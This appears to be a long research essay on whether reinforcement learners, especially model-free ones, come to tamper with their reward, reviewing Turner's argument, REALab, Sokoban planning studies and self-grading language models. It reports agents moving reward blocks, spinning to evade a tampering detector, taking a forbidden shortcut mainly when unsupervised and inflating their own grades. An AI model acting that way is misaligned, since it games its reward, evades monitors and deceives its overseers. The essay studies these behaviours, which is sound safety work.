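They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each of which combined one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could be accurate, reverse the sign of the reward, always read −3 or always read 3. The reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. It could move to any state in one step and was programmed with beliefs about what each sensor would show, so it had nothing to discover.

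Elsewhere in the paper, Everitt and Hutter discuss a different agent, which they designed to have no incentive to tamper. They argue that it will rarely tamper by accident, because in most realistic scenarios tampering "requires deliberate action from the agent's side". If they are right, a model-free learner will rarely start tampering, since it can only start by accident.

### What a reward strengthens

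Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the usual picture of a reward seeker misdescribes how reinforcement learning works. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. The essay is about "reward optimizers", meaning agents that reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. This definition depends only on behaviour, so an agent can meet it even if nothing inside it represents reward.

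In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that makes the robot's recent actions (turning towards the trash, gripping it and carrying it to the can) more likely in similar situations. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so no update has made pressing more likely. Even if its network comes to represent that the button causes updates, that alone does not lead the robot to press it. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something the agent must enjoy.

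Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue it, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training environment is also the only red object, agents that head for red objects get as much reward as agents that head for reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.

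The convergence theorem for Q-learning looks like a more serious problem. It guarantees that a learner will reach the best policy under the reward it receives, and if tampering yields the most reward, the best policy is to tamper. Turner answers with the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that meets the conditions of such a theorem passes the drug's value back one step at a time until the learner sets off to get it. People are not driven to do this because they have not tried everything. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to AI safety, notes in a comment on the essay that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on your own head.

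The reply works for a robot in a kitchen but not for a learner in a simulator, which can explore much further because it can crash a million times and restart each time. Most of the learners in the reward hacking cases above trained in games or simulators.

### A learner that does try everything

Suppose a tidying robot learns with a table of Q-values and has three actions. Putting trash away earns 1, waiting earns nothing, and pressing its own reward button earns 3. Each action ends the run, and the learning rate is 0.1. The robot has already learned to tidy, so the Q-value of tidying is 1 and that of pressing is still 0. On one step in ten it picks one of the three actions at random, so it presses the button about once every 30 steps. After n presses, the Q-value of pressing is

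3 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ),

which is 0.81 after three presses and 1.03 after four. After about 120 steps, the robot prefers the button, and from then on it presses on 93 per cent of steps. It has no idea what the button is connected to.

Turner concedes this case. The learner tries every action repeatedly, so the convergence theorem applies, and in one passage Turner explicitly limits the question to "non-tabular agents". In an experiment by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, the Q-learner did the same thing when it settled on the corrupt tile.

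A policy-gradient learner without a separate exploration rule may behave very differently with the same three rewards. Suppose the robot learns with REINFORCE, initially presses the button once in a million steps, tidies on nearly all the others, and uses the average reward of 1 as its baseline. At a learning rate of 0.1, one press raises the odds of another by about half, to roughly 1.5 in a million. Pressing becomes the usual action after about 35 presses, which take around three million steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, the robot has about a 10 per cent chance of pressing at all. It would almost certainly finish such a run as a reliable tidier, although pressing earns three times as much as tidying.

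The two learners differ in how often they try the button, and this one difference changes the time to takeover from about a hundred steps to several million.

### An early press, and other replies

An AI might press the reward button while exploring early in training. To prevent this, Turner suggests keeping the button out of its reach until it can model the effects of pressing it. Turner expects that by then the AI will be acting to get trash put away, and that it will leave the button alone because it predicts that pressing it would train it to press the button instead of tidying.

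Under this answer, an accidental press would still make the learner more likely to press the button again. The answer also depends on the learner developing a model, which a table of Q-values never does, so the designers of such a learner would have to keep the button out of its reach permanently. One commenter, jacob_cannell, finds it odd to assume that an agent can predict how a reward would change it but does not use that ability to get more reward.

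Another commenter, Wei Dai, describes a more gradual route to reward seeking. An agent that receives its reward as an input might notice that the reward varies with its behaviour and consider trying to raise it. If it leans against trying, a slight change to its network would make it try and earn more reward, so training should push it that way. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, replies that if the agent never acts on the idea, no reward follows and the update has nothing to strengthen. Oliver Sourbut broadly agrees, but points out that a neural network generalises, so rewarding one action can make a similar, untried action more likely. For example, a robot that has earned rewards for pressing elevator buttons might press its own reward button.

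Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose team trained the wedding-party model, doubts that incomplete exploration protects the designers' goal as well as Turner suggests. He argues that the learner would pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly during training, which he calls "an extremely strong condition". A rater sometimes approves of a room that only looks tidy. A learner that hides the trash under the rug then earns more reward than one that throws it away, and it will come across such opportunities during ordinary work. This is a good argument that the learner will game its reward, as the robot with its claw in front of the camera did, but a weaker one that it will go on to tamper with the reward signal, because hiding trash gives it no practice at rewiring a sensor.

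Gwern Branwen objects that knowing a training algorithm is model-free is little help in predicting what the finished system will do, because that depends on the whole system, and model-free training can produce one that plans. Branwen argues that wherever planning earns more reward than habit, a learner that has learned to look ahead will outperform a purely backward-looking one. Turner accepts that a system does optimise reward if it gets most of its power from an explicit search for reward, so the two disagree partly about how often model-free training produces such a system.

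### Foreseeing tampering without choosing it

Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even an agent that plans will not necessarily tamper with its reward signal. The agent Byrnes describes has a world model, which predicts what will happen, and a separate value function, which estimates how much reward a predicted situation will lead to. The agent cannot apply the real reward function to situations it only imagines, so it learns what is rewarding only by receiving rewards.

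Ring and Orseau's agent values each imagined future by the reward it would receive there, whereas Byrnes's agent predicts futures and values them separately. Byrnes's agent may correctly predict that cutting a certain wire would make its reward read 1 and still give that future a low value, because no reward has ever followed anything like it. The agent would then go on tidying instead of cutting the wire.

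Whether the value function assigns value to the reward signal itself depends on how credit has accumulated. Byrnes illustrates one consideration, which he calls "Finders Keepers", with a child who learns early that eating candy brings a reward, and years later that certain signals in its brain predict the same reward. By then the candy already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error left to give the brain signals value, much as in blocking experiments with animals. Timing may also keep the reward signal from gaining value, because credit tends to go to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, and the signal itself comes too late.

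Byrnes does not rule out tampering. If an agent happened to be representing the reward signal when an unexpected reward arrived, some of the credit would go to the signal. He expects this to produce at most a weak drive, in which the agent prefers more reward if other things are equal, rather than a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He still advises against controlling a robot with a literal reward button, because the robot might try to grab the button.

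Hibbard reaches a similar conclusion by introspection. Using his model of the world, he predicts that addiction to methamphetamine would stop him from valuing his health and his marriage. He judges this bad by his present values, so he does not start taking it.

This protection ends once the agent has tampered successfully. The first reward it gets by tampering is unexpected, so the prediction error is large and the value of what it has just done goes up. Its world model then helps it tamper again, perhaps by a better method. A model-free learner never has this protection, because it cannot recognise the wire as a danger to its present behaviour and avoid it. However, it also cannot work out from a wiring diagram that the wire is worth cutting.

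### Two places to interfere

How easily a learner can stumble on tampering depends on what it would have to change. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Tampering with the function includes corrupting the human feedback that trains it. In a hypothetical example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

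They illustrate both kinds in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. In the version for function tampering, the reward at each step is

R = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want D to be 1 and K to be −1, but the program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks over a tile that represents the user, both numbers change to their intended values. Two other tiles each flip the sign of one number when the agent steps on them. The best policy under the observed reward is to make both numbers 1 and collect all the rocks and diamonds. A rock and a diamond in the goal area then earn 2 per step, although their rewards would cancel out under the intended values.

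In the version for input tampering, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. This kind of tampering can put an agent at a disadvantage, because it may need the information it has covered up. The disadvantage disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

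Everitt and colleagues use these grids to establish when tampering would raise an agent's observed reward. They deliberately assume little about what kind of agent would discover this, and they expect the answer to matter mostly for systems capable enough to use it. Tampering in the grids themselves takes little capability, because the agent can step on the special tiles like any other square, and a Q-learner wandering at random would do so early in training. Outside such grids, false inputs are probably easier to stumble on than changes to a program, since moving and turning already affect what a camera records. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle interfered with an input by eating something. Rewriting a reward program on another computer would take a long and exact series of actions, usually with no reward along the way.

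### REALab

Most simulators compute the reward outside the simulated world, where the agent's actions can't affect it. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind built a three-dimensional world where the agent's actions can affect the reward. The agent collects apples, and the program that scores it can pass on the reward only by moving two blocks in the same room. The reward the agent receives is the distance between the blocks along one axis.

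The agent can push, carry and throw these blocks like any other object. One of them, the base, marks the zero point, and at each step the program sets the other block at a distance from the base's original position. Moving the second block corrupts only the next reading, because the program then puts the block back, but moving the base corrupts every later reading. If the agent shifts the base 5 units away from the other block, every reward from then on is 5 higher, whether or not the agent collects any apples.

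Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several learners in this world. Each small apple was worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The best plan was to gather the small apples, stand on a sensor to open the door, and take the large one. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading from the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the value the program had written.

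| Learner | Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning | Reward, secure | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval Q-learning | Approval, read from the blocks | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval policy gradient | Approval, read from the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |

The first two learners used R2D2, a model-free descendant of DQN with a memory. With a secure reward, the agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so the 6 per cent presumably reflects accidental bumps. With the reward in the blocks, the agent went straight to them, carried them to new places and ignored the apples. It observed rewards roughly 300 times as large as in the secure version.

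The approval learners received a score for each action that already took its long-term consequences into account, so they trained with a discount factor of 0 and aimed only for the highest score at the current step. Uesato and colleagues describe these learners gathering apples until their path happened to take them next to a block. They then picked it up or threw it, and some went back to the apples afterwards. They never went out of their way to reach a block, because with this discount factor no credit passes back from the tampering to the steps that led there. The ordinary Q-learner had a normal discount factor, so credit did pass back, and it learned to walk to the blocks from the start.

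Kumar and colleagues also describe a learner that learned to copy a demonstrator's actions, which it received through the blocks. It could in principle have made its task easier by fixing the blocks in one position, so that the demonstration never changed. It left the blocks alone and gathered apples, though less successfully than the demonstrator. Its training rewarded accurate copying and did not reinforce actions based on the readings that followed them.

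Uesato and colleagues then tried to stop the Q-learner with a second network, trained on labelled examples to recognise tampering. The learner lost reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that estimate passed 50 per cent. The detector ended 98 per cent of episodes when tested on a tampering agent that had not trained against it. An agent that trained against it took longer to start tampering but eventually did so in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it escaped detection. It had learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. The agent was given no model of the detector. As with Armstrong's camera, the detector affected what the agent learned only through the rewards that different movements brought.

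The results are clear, but they come from only two training runs per learner, or three for the ordinary Q-learner, whose tampering rate varied by 20 per cent between runs. Uesato and colleagues attribute this variation to the enormous rewards, which made its training unstable. The result for the approval policy gradient is the most relevant to Turner's claim because that learner used PPO. It tampered three times as often as the learner with a secure reward, but it still earned 13.4 and did not seek out the blocks, so it was hardly a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The experiments did not include a PPO learner with an ordinary reward and a normal discount factor, which would have been a more direct test.

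The Q-learner that ignored the apples fits Turner's definition, at least in this room, but it may have learned only a habit of carrying these particular blocks. An experimenter could test this by storing the reward in a different object and seeing whether the trained agent looks for it. A learner with only the habit would keep moving the old blocks until further training changed its Q-values.

### How often exploration gets there

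Kumar and colleagues report the most informative result for this dispute among the limitations of their platform. Agents could do well at the tasks without noticing the blocks, and in several experiments the researchers had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples. When the blocks were too far away, the agents did not explore enough to learn that tampering was possible. The figure of 78 per cent therefore describes what a learner does once tampering is within reach, and does not indicate how often a learner will discover tampering elsewhere.

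Turner and the critics largely agree about what happens after a learner has collected many tampered rewards, but they disagree about whether and how often exploration will lead it to tamper. A learner that tampers by accident with probability p at each step will do so about pN times in N steps. The Q-learner in REALab trained for 24 hours, or about 300 million steps if it kept the pace that Uesato and colleagues report for the other agents. An accident that happens once in a million steps would then occur about 300 times. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, junk answers spread after a similar number of rewards. That study used a language model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that rare accidents can matter in long runs.

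Kumar and colleagues list several conditions that make such accidents more likely. One is that a single action can have large effects. A motor command moves a joint slightly, but an instruction to a lower-level controller can set off a long series of movements, and one such instruction may be enough to tamper with the reward. Another is that the task closely involves the source of the reward. A robot that stacks crates while its supervisor watches from another room has few chances to influence the supervisor's ratings, but an assistant that talks with its supervisor all day influences them whether or not anyone intended it to. Some of its remarks will happen to make the supervisor easier to please, and the resulting ratings will reinforce those remarks. Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach, which is feasible for the robot but much harder for the assistant, because its work consists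 of talking to the person who holds the button.

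## Does training without a world model leave the learner without one?

Training without a world model can still produce a learner that has one, because "model-free" describes only the training algorithm. As Gwern Branwen objected to Turner, model-free training can turn a large neural network into a system that plans. A network is more likely to acquire a model if it has memory and its training tasks vary.

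### Two arms that swap

A slot machine has two arms. The left pays 1 and the right pays nothing. A small network with no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left arm 99 per cent of the time. Then someone swaps the payouts. If training has ended, the network keeps pulling the left arm 99 per cent of the time. If training continues, the simplest version of REINFORCE changes the policy only when the network pulls the right arm and receives a reward. At a learning rate of 0.1, the network needs 28 such rewards before it pulls the right arm more often than the left, which takes about 590 pulls on average. After the next swap, it has to unlearn the right arm in the same slow way.

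A recurrent network carries a memory, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. Suppose such a network receives its previous action and reward as input, and REINFORCE trains it on a long series of pulls during which the arms occasionally swap. After training, the experimenter freezes the network's weights. When the arms swap again, the network pulls the wrong arm a few times and then changes to the other one.

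How many failures a gambler should wait for before switching arms depends on the odds that the arms have swapped. Suppose the good arm pays on 80 per cent of pulls and the bad arm on 20 per cent, and the odds that the arms have just swapped are 1 to 999. A failure on the current arm is four times as likely if they have swapped, so each failure multiplies the odds by four. The odds are 256 to 999 after four failures and 1,024 to 999 after five, so an ideal gambler switches after the fifth. REINFORCE pushes the recurrent network towards the same behaviour because switching much earlier or later earns less reward. REINFORCE has no variable for the odds of a swap, but the network's hidden state comes to track something equivalent.

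*RL²* (2016) tested this idea by using a slow, general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network on many randomly generated slot machines and small Markov decision processes. On new problems, the trained network did nearly as well as human-designed algorithms for such problems, and it stored what it learned about each problem in its hidden state.

The network acquires this ability only if its training includes variation. If the left arm had paid out throughout training, a recurrent network would have been no more likely to learn to switch than the plain one. The example is also too simple to prove that the network contains much of a model. A rule that counts failures and switches at five would behave the same way, and with only two arms, a model of the machine would add almost nothing to that count. To tell a model from a rule of thumb, researchers need to use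 a harder problem and examine the network's internals.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Some pushes cannot be undone, so a single wrong one can make a level unsolvable, and it helps to think ahead. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on the game with a model-free actor-critic method. The network had three layers with memory and ran through them three times before each move. It had no component for simulating the game.

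After a billion steps of training, Guez and colleagues' network solved 99 per cent of levels it had not seen before, while a rival design with built-in forward simulation solved 84 per cent. When they trained the network on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller network of the same kind. When they raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the larger network's success fell by only 3.5 per cent.

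They then made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change, but the network kept computing, and it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not benefit. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that the benefit of idle time appeared within 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network had learned to solve those without the extra time.

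Guez and colleagues define planning by such behaviour, whatever happens inside the network. But a large enough collection of rules of thumb might behave the same way. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a network of the same design and looked for plans in its hidden state.

Each layer of the hidden state contains 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers would encode the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They tested the guess with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. After training on 3,000 games, the probes predicted both directions in 1,000 new games far better than similar probes given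 only the board. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The network formed the routes gradually as it computed. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, it extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes it replaced a short, unworkable route with a longer one. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes matched the player's later actions more closely.

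Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built 25 layouts, each in eight orientations, in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. The network normally took the short path. On the squares of that path, they added to the hidden state the pattern that the probe had associated with "the player will never step here". On the first square of the long path, they added the pattern for stepping onto it. With these edits in the third layer, the network took the long path and solved the level in 98.8 per cent of cases, against 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar size. Edits that steered a box along a longer route worked in 80.6 per cent of cases, against 4.1 per cent for random patterns. In the first layer, the box edits were less effective, working in 56.2 per cent of cases against 31.5 per cent for random patterns.

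These edits are good evidence that the network acts on the routes it stores. The evidence that it compares routes by their predicted consequences is weaker because it comes from selected examples. Sokoban also suits this network unusually well, since the whole board is visible, every push has a predictable result, and the hidden state has the same grid shape as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network without memory, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes in more detail how particular parts of the hidden state represent a route and how the network's filters extend it.

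Such a network can use a complete solution without first stumbling on it, since every new level requires a sequence of moves it has never made on that board. If it were trained on many layouts of Armstrong's block-pushing game, it could presumably work out how to block the camera on a new layout at the first attempt. It would still have had to learn from earlier layouts that a run continues when a block stands in the camera's view.

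### What competence implies

The Sokoban studies examined one kind of network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about agents that accept goals as input, regardless of how they work or were trained. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a key, opening a door and then reaching a machine. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. The agent must be competent at all goals up to some depth n, meaning that its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

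The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent must be able to observe the state fully and to get from any state to any other, and the rules must not change over time. Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

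|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound on the error is 0.25 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. An agent therefore needs a more accurate model to be competent at longer tasks. It may still be competent without having learned rare transitions, because the error can be large compared with their small probability.

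The proof relies on giving the agent choices between two mutually exclusive goals. For instance, to find out how often a stiff door opens when pushed, one could let the agent choose between "it opens at most k times in 100 pushes" and "it opens more than k times". A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so if its choice changes when k passes 30, the door opens on about 30 per cent of pushes. One can therefore learn this from the agent's choices without inspecting its internals.

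A second theorem shows that short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent pursues only goals that its next action must achieve, even a perfect policy gives no information about how large the transition probabilities are, so the agent need not have learned them.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agent became able to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe, and shows that competence at a narrower class of goals is enough.

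The theorem is weaker than the word "contain" in these titles suggests. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every state and goal would satisfy the conditions without computing any predictions. The theorem also does not apply to an agent trained for a single purpose, such as the boat in CoastRunners, because nobody can give that agent other goals to choose between. Richens and colleagues' conclusion that there is no model-free path to general agents therefore does not cover narrow ones.

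### Learners that do lack a model

A Q-learner that stores its values in a table is the clearest case of a learner without a world model, but an outsider can still extract some information about the environment from the table. In the corridor example, the first step earns nothing and has a value of 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, it must lead to a state worth 9 / 0.9 = 10, which identifies the next position. If each action in a given state always led to the same result and no two states had the same value, a person who knew the rewards could reconstruct the whole map this way. The Q-learner never does this calculation. It just looks up the action with the highest value and takes it, so it has no model in the sense of something it can use to predict.

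Bandit learners choose among actions in a single situation, as with the slot machine. They have even less to model, because their actions do not affect which situation comes next. Bandit learners without a memory of past rewards belong in the same group as tabular learners. Small reactive networks, which map the current input directly to an action, also belong there if they have trained on one narrow task. The plain network on the slot machine is an extreme example of such a network.

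Many of the learners that took famous shortcuts fall between these cases and the Sokoban network. The Q-learner in REALab, for example, had a memory, so it may have learned to predict how the blocks affected its reward, not just formed a habit of carrying them. Probes and edits like those Bush and colleagues used could help settle this, but the experiment included none.

### Language models start with predictions

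A language model tuned by policy gradients is outside this class because it first learns to predict enormous amounts of human text. Reinforcement learning trains it in skills such as mathematics and coding only afterwards, as Dharna and colleagues describe. The text includes computer programs with their outputs, accounts of games, and conversations in which people react to flattery. To predict such text well, the network has to learn something about how programs, games and people respond, so it already has this knowledge when PPO or GRPO begins to adjust it.

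During a task, the model also reads the record of its earlier actions and their results. Like the recurrent network on the slot machine, it can change its behaviour without any change to its weights. And it can write out a plan and examine it before acting.

Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models released in 2025 on their text grid worlds before training any models on them. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking inferred that the arrows formed a circuit and drove laps, earning 48.4 in true reward. A Q-learner could only have moved at random until it received rewards. Prior knowledge can lead a learner to the intended task as well as to a shortcut.

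GPT-5-mini instead stepped back and forth over an arrow tile, and continued even after noting the oscillation in its written reasoning. Çağatan and Zhao describe this as reward hacking, but it was a poor strategy on both measures, and its observed reward was only 9.4, less than half that of the model that drove laps. In a test of safe shutdown, by contrast, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well by accident, because it mistook the tile that switches it off for an object to collect and walked into it.

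Çağatan and Zhao tested models on Absent Supervisor, a grid in which the agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden tile. The observed reward penalizes this only when a supervisor is present, whereas the true reward always penalizes it. All four untrained models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 in true reward. Since the prompts did not mention the penalty, these models were probably taking the shortest way to the goal.

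After training with GRPO, a model with 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 40, close to the estimated maximum, and a true reward of about 25. An agent that crossed the forbidden tile under supervision could not have come so close to the maximum observed reward. This suggests that the model had learned to use the shortcut mainly when unsupervised, although Çağatan and Zhao do not draw this conclusion. A table of Q-values with separate entries for supervised and unsupervised situations would learn the same seemingly cunning behavior from the same rewards.

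Çağatan and Zhao also tried to prevent the shortcut in a smaller model. A prompt urging the model to consider unexplored regions delayed the shortcut but did not stop it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two made no difference.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave language models direct control of their reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer between 0 and 1, and this grade became its reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In a third, it gave no grade.

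If honest work earns at most r per step and a model can always give itself a grade of 1, doing so beats honest work by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. As this predicts, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the model that did not grade itself. Llama's grades exceeded its real performance by about 0.92. They still exceeded it by about 0.55 when they had no effect on the reward, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence and the reward added the rest. For film reviews the excess was only about 0.20. Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades, which indicates that a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

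This is reward tampering, since the model wrote the grade that determined its reward, but it required no foresight. Grades were among the model's ordinary outputs, and they were high from the start, so REINFORCE only had to strengthen them, as it would have for a learner with no knowledge at all. Africa and Ting's experiment therefore confirms that a policy-gradient learner will tamper when tampering is easy to find, but does not show that a language model would seek it out. A better test would be to tell a model how its reward is computed and check whether it uses a loophole on its first attempt, before any reward could have reinforced doing so.

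### What a model changes

A world model lets a learner do its trial and error without acting. In the hypothetical racing game, a learner with an accurate model could use it to make the roughly 256 tries needed to find the loop, then drive the loop on its first real lap. It could also find exploits that need a long, exact sequence of actions, if it searches the model more efficiently than random play searches the world. Both advantages depend on the model predicting the exploit correctly.

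When a world model is wrong, the learner may exploit the model instead of the world. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a player to survive monsters' fireballs in a scene from the shooting game Doom. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a recurrent network to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a much smaller network, the controller, entirely inside these predictions. It earned one point for each step it survived, up to 2,100.

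In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could find them because it received the predicting network's hidden state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

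To fix this, they made the simulated game more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They then tested each controller in the real game, where a random player survives for 210 steps on average.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.5 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

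The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the first row, although the first row is the most dramatic, because the controller's own movements produced the error. According to *World Models* (2018), the longer version of the paper, the monsters at the first row's temperature never fire whatever the player does, so the controller had nothing to exploit or learn.

The controller did not plan, either. An evolutionary algorithm improved it by trial and error, using the learned model in place of the game. Box surfing in hide-and-seek was similar because learners also found a fault in a simulator, but they stayed in that simulator and kept the benefit. Once the Doom controller moved to the real game, its tricks earned neither the proxy reward nor the true one.

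*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a general result, using a definition modelled on the one that Skalse and colleagues gave for rewards. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_model(π) < J_model(π′),

where J_true is the return a policy can expect in the real environment and J_model the return the model predicts. In other words, the model ranks the worse policy higher. Over the set of all stochastic policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or unless the model or reality rates them all the same. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic does not help.

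The paper also proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking by replacing the faulty model with a second reward function, but the reverse is not true. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the learner presses, a designer can reward the wrong button, but a model's errors about the button's later effects cannot change which policy scores higher.

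As with hackable rewards, the theorem requires only that a bad pair of policies exist, and the difference between them may be tiny. The paper therefore asks how far ahead a learner can safely plan if the designer tolerates small errors of ranking. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action. The model and reality will never disagree about two policies by more than ε on both sides as long as

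1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The left-hand side is roughly the number of steps that matter to a learner with discount factor γ. If the designer tolerates an ε of 1 and the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability, the limit is 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. To extend the limit to 101 steps, the model can misplace only 0.01 per cent. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the horizon about ninefold. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions.

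*RENEW* (2026), which proposes using preferences to repair faulty models, calls model exploitation the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning. Model-free training offers some protection because the learner always acts in its real training environment. If the Sokoban network's internal plan relies on a push that does not work, the level stays unsolved and the next update makes other plans more likely.

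This correction works only where the mistake lowers the reward. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models that learned to walk into the water on Island Navigation had mistaken it for the goal. Training reinforced this mistake because it saved them points.

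## How much harm can such a learner do?

A learner without a world model is unlikely to cause a single, planned disaster, but if it acts on many people and nobody checks the results, small harms can add up to serious damage. It can also do damage without reward hacking, when the designer chooses a reward that leaves out something important and the learner does exactly what the designer intended but harms someone else. Some of the harm that people blame on reinforcement learning comes from software that may not use it.

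### The case for a low ceiling

A trading program with a good model of a stock exchange could predict that crashing the exchange once would make a fortune, and cause the crash at the first opportunity. A model-free program would have to profit from many crashes before it learned to cause them regularly. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, junk answers earned at least 234 rewards before they spread noticeably. An exchange would change its rules long before it had crashed that many times.

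This limit disappears if the program trains in a simulator that includes crashes, because the program could then bring a well-practised habit to the real exchange. The limit therefore protects people only against harms that the training environment leaves out.

Such habits also depend on the setting in which they were learned. A robot's table of Q-values for one maze is of no use in another. A neural network generalises to similar states, but without a model of why a trick works, it cannot adapt the trick to different rules.

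A learner that has found a good source of reward often does little else. The boat in CoastRunners circled in its lagoon, and the Q-learner in REALab ignored the apples. A writer on an AI safety forum took this idea much further, arguing that an agent able to rewrite its own goal function would replace it with the largest number the computer can store and then stop interacting with the world. The writer concluded that such an agent would be useless but would not threaten humanity. The argument concerns advanced agents that can escape confinement and edit their own source code, and the writer later abandoned most of it in response to Turner's essay on reward. One commenter had objected that the agent could never be certain its plan had worked, so it might seize computers everywhere to become more confident.

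That objection applies less to a simple learner, which does not calculate how likely it is to lose its reward. It would start to defend the source of its reward only if defensive actions happened to bring more reward.

However, a useless machine can still do harm if people depend on it. A cleaning robot that spins in a corner only leaves the floor dirty, but an insulin pump that stops responding to its patient can kill. Amodei and colleagues note that machines that directly control things such as industrial processes can cause harm that people may be unable to correct. Dharna and colleagues point out that engineers have already used reinforcement learning to run data centres and control the plasma in fusion reactors.

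### Why a simple learner might do great harm

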